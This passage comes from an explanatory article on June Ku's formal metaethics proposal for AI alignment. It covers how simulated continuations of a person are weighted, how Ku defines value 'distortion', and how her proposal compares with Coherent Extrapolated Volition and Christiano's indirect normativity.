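|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet year | X | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Busy life | Y | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Commune | Y | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The nephew wins by 0.72 to 0.63. Without the similarity scores, the sanctuary would win by 1.5 to 0.9, because the woman from the commune would count as much as the woman who had spent a year thinking.

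The verdict is fairly sensitive to the numbers. If the third continuation's similarity were above 0.2, the sanctuary would win. It would also win if there were two more continuations like the third, each as likely as the others, since Y would then have 0.54 + 3 × 0.09 = 0.81. The computer can avoid counting one continuation three times by dividing its likelihood among the copies. But each continuation's likelihood depends on the circumstances in which the computer imagines Iris living. Ku accepts that it has to imagine her in some circumstances, and that these will influence her.

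The result also depends on how the scores are combined. If the computer added them instead of multiplying, X would score 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 and Y would score 1.5 + 1.0 = 2.5, so the sanctuary would win. A good argument for multiplying is that a complete stranger should count for nothing, however well she reasons. But this is a claim about which of Iris's possible selves should speak for her, and Iris's own criteria may not include it.

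### Distortion and taste

Ku defines a distortion as any change in a person's values that is "not governed by satisfying higher-order decision criteria". She expects this to include changes caused by noise, bias and mere association, though these examples are not part of the definition. Iris's new passion for animals is a distortion because she didn't come to it by satisfying any of her higher-order criteria.

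This seems to define a kind of error without an independent standard. It also distinguishes the effect of Yudkowsky's pill from that of a good argument. The pill's effect is a distortion because his criteria did not produce the desire to kill, whether or not killing is really wrong. If he learns from an argument that two of his values conflict, and he gives one up because his criteria require it, that change is not a distortion.

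Suppose that one of Iris's criteria favours desires that make her less anxious, and a blow to the head relieves her anxiety by removing her desire to travel. The change satisfies the criterion only by luck and was not governed by it, so it is still a distortion.

Ku explains values by facts about brains and their possible continuations, so her account is probably a naturalistic reduction and avoids Hussain's regress. But the definition of a distortion applies only to *changes*, so it leaves out some things we would call mistakes, such as Bob's existing prejudice about accents. That prejudice is part of the simulation's starting point, and it will lose its influence only if it conflicts with Bob's criteria. Ku says she did not intend distortion to cover all irrationality. She introduced it to correct for the influences that come with any simulated life.

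The definition may also cover too much. A man who moves to his wife's village and slowly comes to love it probably doesn't consult any criteria. Under the definition, his love of the village is a distortion unless one of his criteria allows for attachments formed this way.

A reader of the 2019 outline asked how Ku could tell what counts as a distortion, since "one person's bias may be another person's taste". Ku answered that she could only repeat her definition, but that definition does distinguish the two. A fondness for happy endings may be a harmless taste in someone who reads for pleasure, and a bias in a prize judge whose own criteria require her to ignore it.

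The same reader thought that people are unique largely because of their distortions, and that without these distortions everyone would follow the same norm. Ku replied that what a shared norm requires can still depend on a person's current state. For example, under a norm of keeping one's harmless tastes, one person should go on drinking stout and another should go on wearing yellow.

The reader also asked whether a higher-order criterion could itself be a distortion. Ku would not call it a distortion, even if the person ends up rejecting it. She compares it to a prima facie reason, which counts unless something else overrules it. We can still ask whether a criterion is rational, but only by applying other higher-order criteria, or the criterion itself if it covers its own case. A person's criteria can therefore correct one another, but if they all agree, nothing in Ku's account can show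 that they are wrong.

This means the coherent Caligula has made no mistake if all his criteria support cruelty. Ku mostly doesn't believe in norms that apply to every agent. She expects humans' criteria to overlap a good deal because of shared evolutionary history, with some differences due to development and environment.

In the last step, however, Ku's AI combines everyone's values, not just Caligula's, using a social welfare function, which turns many people's preferences into one ranking. This might protect his victims, but it doesn't show that he has any reason to spare them. The rule also needs further work. One reader pointed out that the AI can't tell from a ranking of outcomes whether to choose the middle outcome or a gamble with equal chances of the best and the worst. Ku agreed, and said that people's preferences would probably have to rank gambles as well. The reader added that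 the compromise can change if we treat two outcomes as one. Ku replied that she was assuming the computer already had a correct way of dividing the world into outcomes.

### Whose explanation counts as best

Readers raised a different difficulty after Ku gave a talk on the project in 2021. One doubted that the right description of a person's desires could come from the brain alone, and gave the example of a thermostat in which a metal strip bends and closes a switch. We can't tell whether the thermostat is meant to warm or cool the room until we know whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner.

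Ku replied that the simplest systems that represent anything refer only to their own sensory states. People can refer to things outside themselves because they reason about causes. If Nadia puts the kettle on when she smells smoke from the neighbour's chimney, we might describe her as thinking about the smell or about whatever is causing it. Ku would choose the second description if it better explained her behaviour and the workings of her brain. The computer can then use its model of the world to identify the cause.

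The reader answered by asking for whom the explanation is better. Laplace's demon, an imaginary being who knows the state of every particle, could predict which button a person will press without mentioning beliefs or desires. The reader would want to tell the demon to describe people by their own standards of what counts as believing and wanting.

Ku had already said that beliefs and desires are real physical states that play the right role in the brain and in behaviour. To specify that role, she combines David Chalmers's account of when a physical system carries out a computation with Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what something will do by treating it as rational. This gives her a reasonable answer to part of the objection. The demon doesn't need to describe Nadia as wanting tea, but he could still work out that one such description compresses her behaviour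 more than another.

The demon would still need to know how to weigh compression against charity. The reader's suggestion doesn't obviously help, because the demon would have to interpret people's brains before he could find out their standards of interpretation. Ku's requirements are sensible for anybody trying to understand another person. But if two sensible weightings gave Bob different criteria, nothing in the proposal would make one interpretation of him correct.

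### Criteria that resist reflection

Another reader worried that people's moral views depend heavily on competition for status. Someone might profess a doctrine because her friends admire it, and want to protect it from further reflection because she would lose those friends if she changed her mind. The reader asked what Ku's algorithm would do if many people wanted to protect their views in this way.

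Ku agreed that status and other biases shape what people believe about morality, but did not see this as a problem for her theory. She said that a person's conscious desires and present moral opinions matter little unless they meet the standards the person implicitly uses when reflecting. If the woman's implicit standards favour dropping beliefs she holds only to please her friends, the continuations in which she gives up the doctrine will get more weight.

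This works if the wish to freeze her views is an ordinary desire that her criteria oppose, but not if it is itself one of her deepest criteria. Suppose she belongs to a sect and judges every way of thinking by whether it preserves the sect's teaching. The continuations that best satisfy her criteria will be those in which she never seriously questions that teaching. Ku might expect to find another criterion in her brain, perhaps a concern for truth, that overrules this one. That is plausible for most people, but if she has no such criterion, Ku's account gives no grounds for saying she ought to reflect.

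### Two earlier proposals

Ku's proposal is one of several attempts to define an AI's goal indirectly. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, for instance, defines the value of a possible world as how good the article's author would judge that world to be after an idealised process of reflection.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) proposes that an AI should act on what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", so far as people's wishes would then agree. Yudkowsky also measures distance from the present person, partly by how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to her. Ku's similarity depends instead on whether the person's own criteria governed the change. A wish that Iris reached by careful reasoning over many decades could therefore be distant by Yudkowsky's measure but close by Ku's.

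According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed taking a mathematical model of one human brain, placing it in a specified environment where it can think about the good for centuries, and giving the AI whatever utility function it comes up with. This definition is fairly precise even though nobody could carry out the computation, just as there is a definite number of primes below a number too large to write down. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) says he does not think this is an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

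Ku objects that Christiano simulates people's biases along with their reasoning. After a few centuries in such strange circumstances, the deliberator might have stopped making progress, gone mad or become somebody else. She thinks it is cleaner to understand a person's normative reasoning and extrapolate only that. But this fits rather badly with her decision to stop extracting people's criteria and simulate continuations of their brains instead. These continuations can also go mad. Her proposal's advantage is that it gives less weight to those that do, provided the computer has correctly identified the person's criteria.

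### What Ku built and tested

Ku wrote the proposal in setlX, a little-known programming language based on set theory. In comments under *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, she estimated that about 42 per cent of the code's procedures had automated tests. These were mostly the easier procedures, because it is hard to test a program designed for an infinitely powerful computer on an ordinary one. She expected the untested parts to have many fairly minor bugs.

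One reader doubted that anyone knew how to compute some of the functions in the code, such as the one that assigns each brain the values of its rational self. Ku replied that the only uncomputable quantity she knew of was Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces given data, and that a finite approximation could replace it. She thought the rest was computable in principle, though it would take an absurdly large number of steps. Another reader thought the approach was unworkable in practice but might serve, like AIXI, as a model of the ideal.

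Nobody has a complete causal model of a human brain, so the code has never worked out a real person's values. If every procedure passed its tests, that would show that the program carries out Ku's definition, but not that the definition is correct. In July 2026, Ku's page on the forum where she had presented the project listed no posts about it after the 2021 talk.

More recent work may help with the practical problem of finding out what people value. People care about far more than they show in their behaviour, but de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that human values have a rational structure that generates some of them from others, so an AI could infer values from other values as well as from actions. If a father cares about his daughter's lungs and believes that smoke damages them, the AI could infer that he wants a smoke-free kitchen before he has done anything to clear the smoke. This could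 make it possible to estimate someone's values without a complete model of their brain, but it doesn't settle how much weight Ku should give to charity, or which of Iris's continuations should decide who gets the house.
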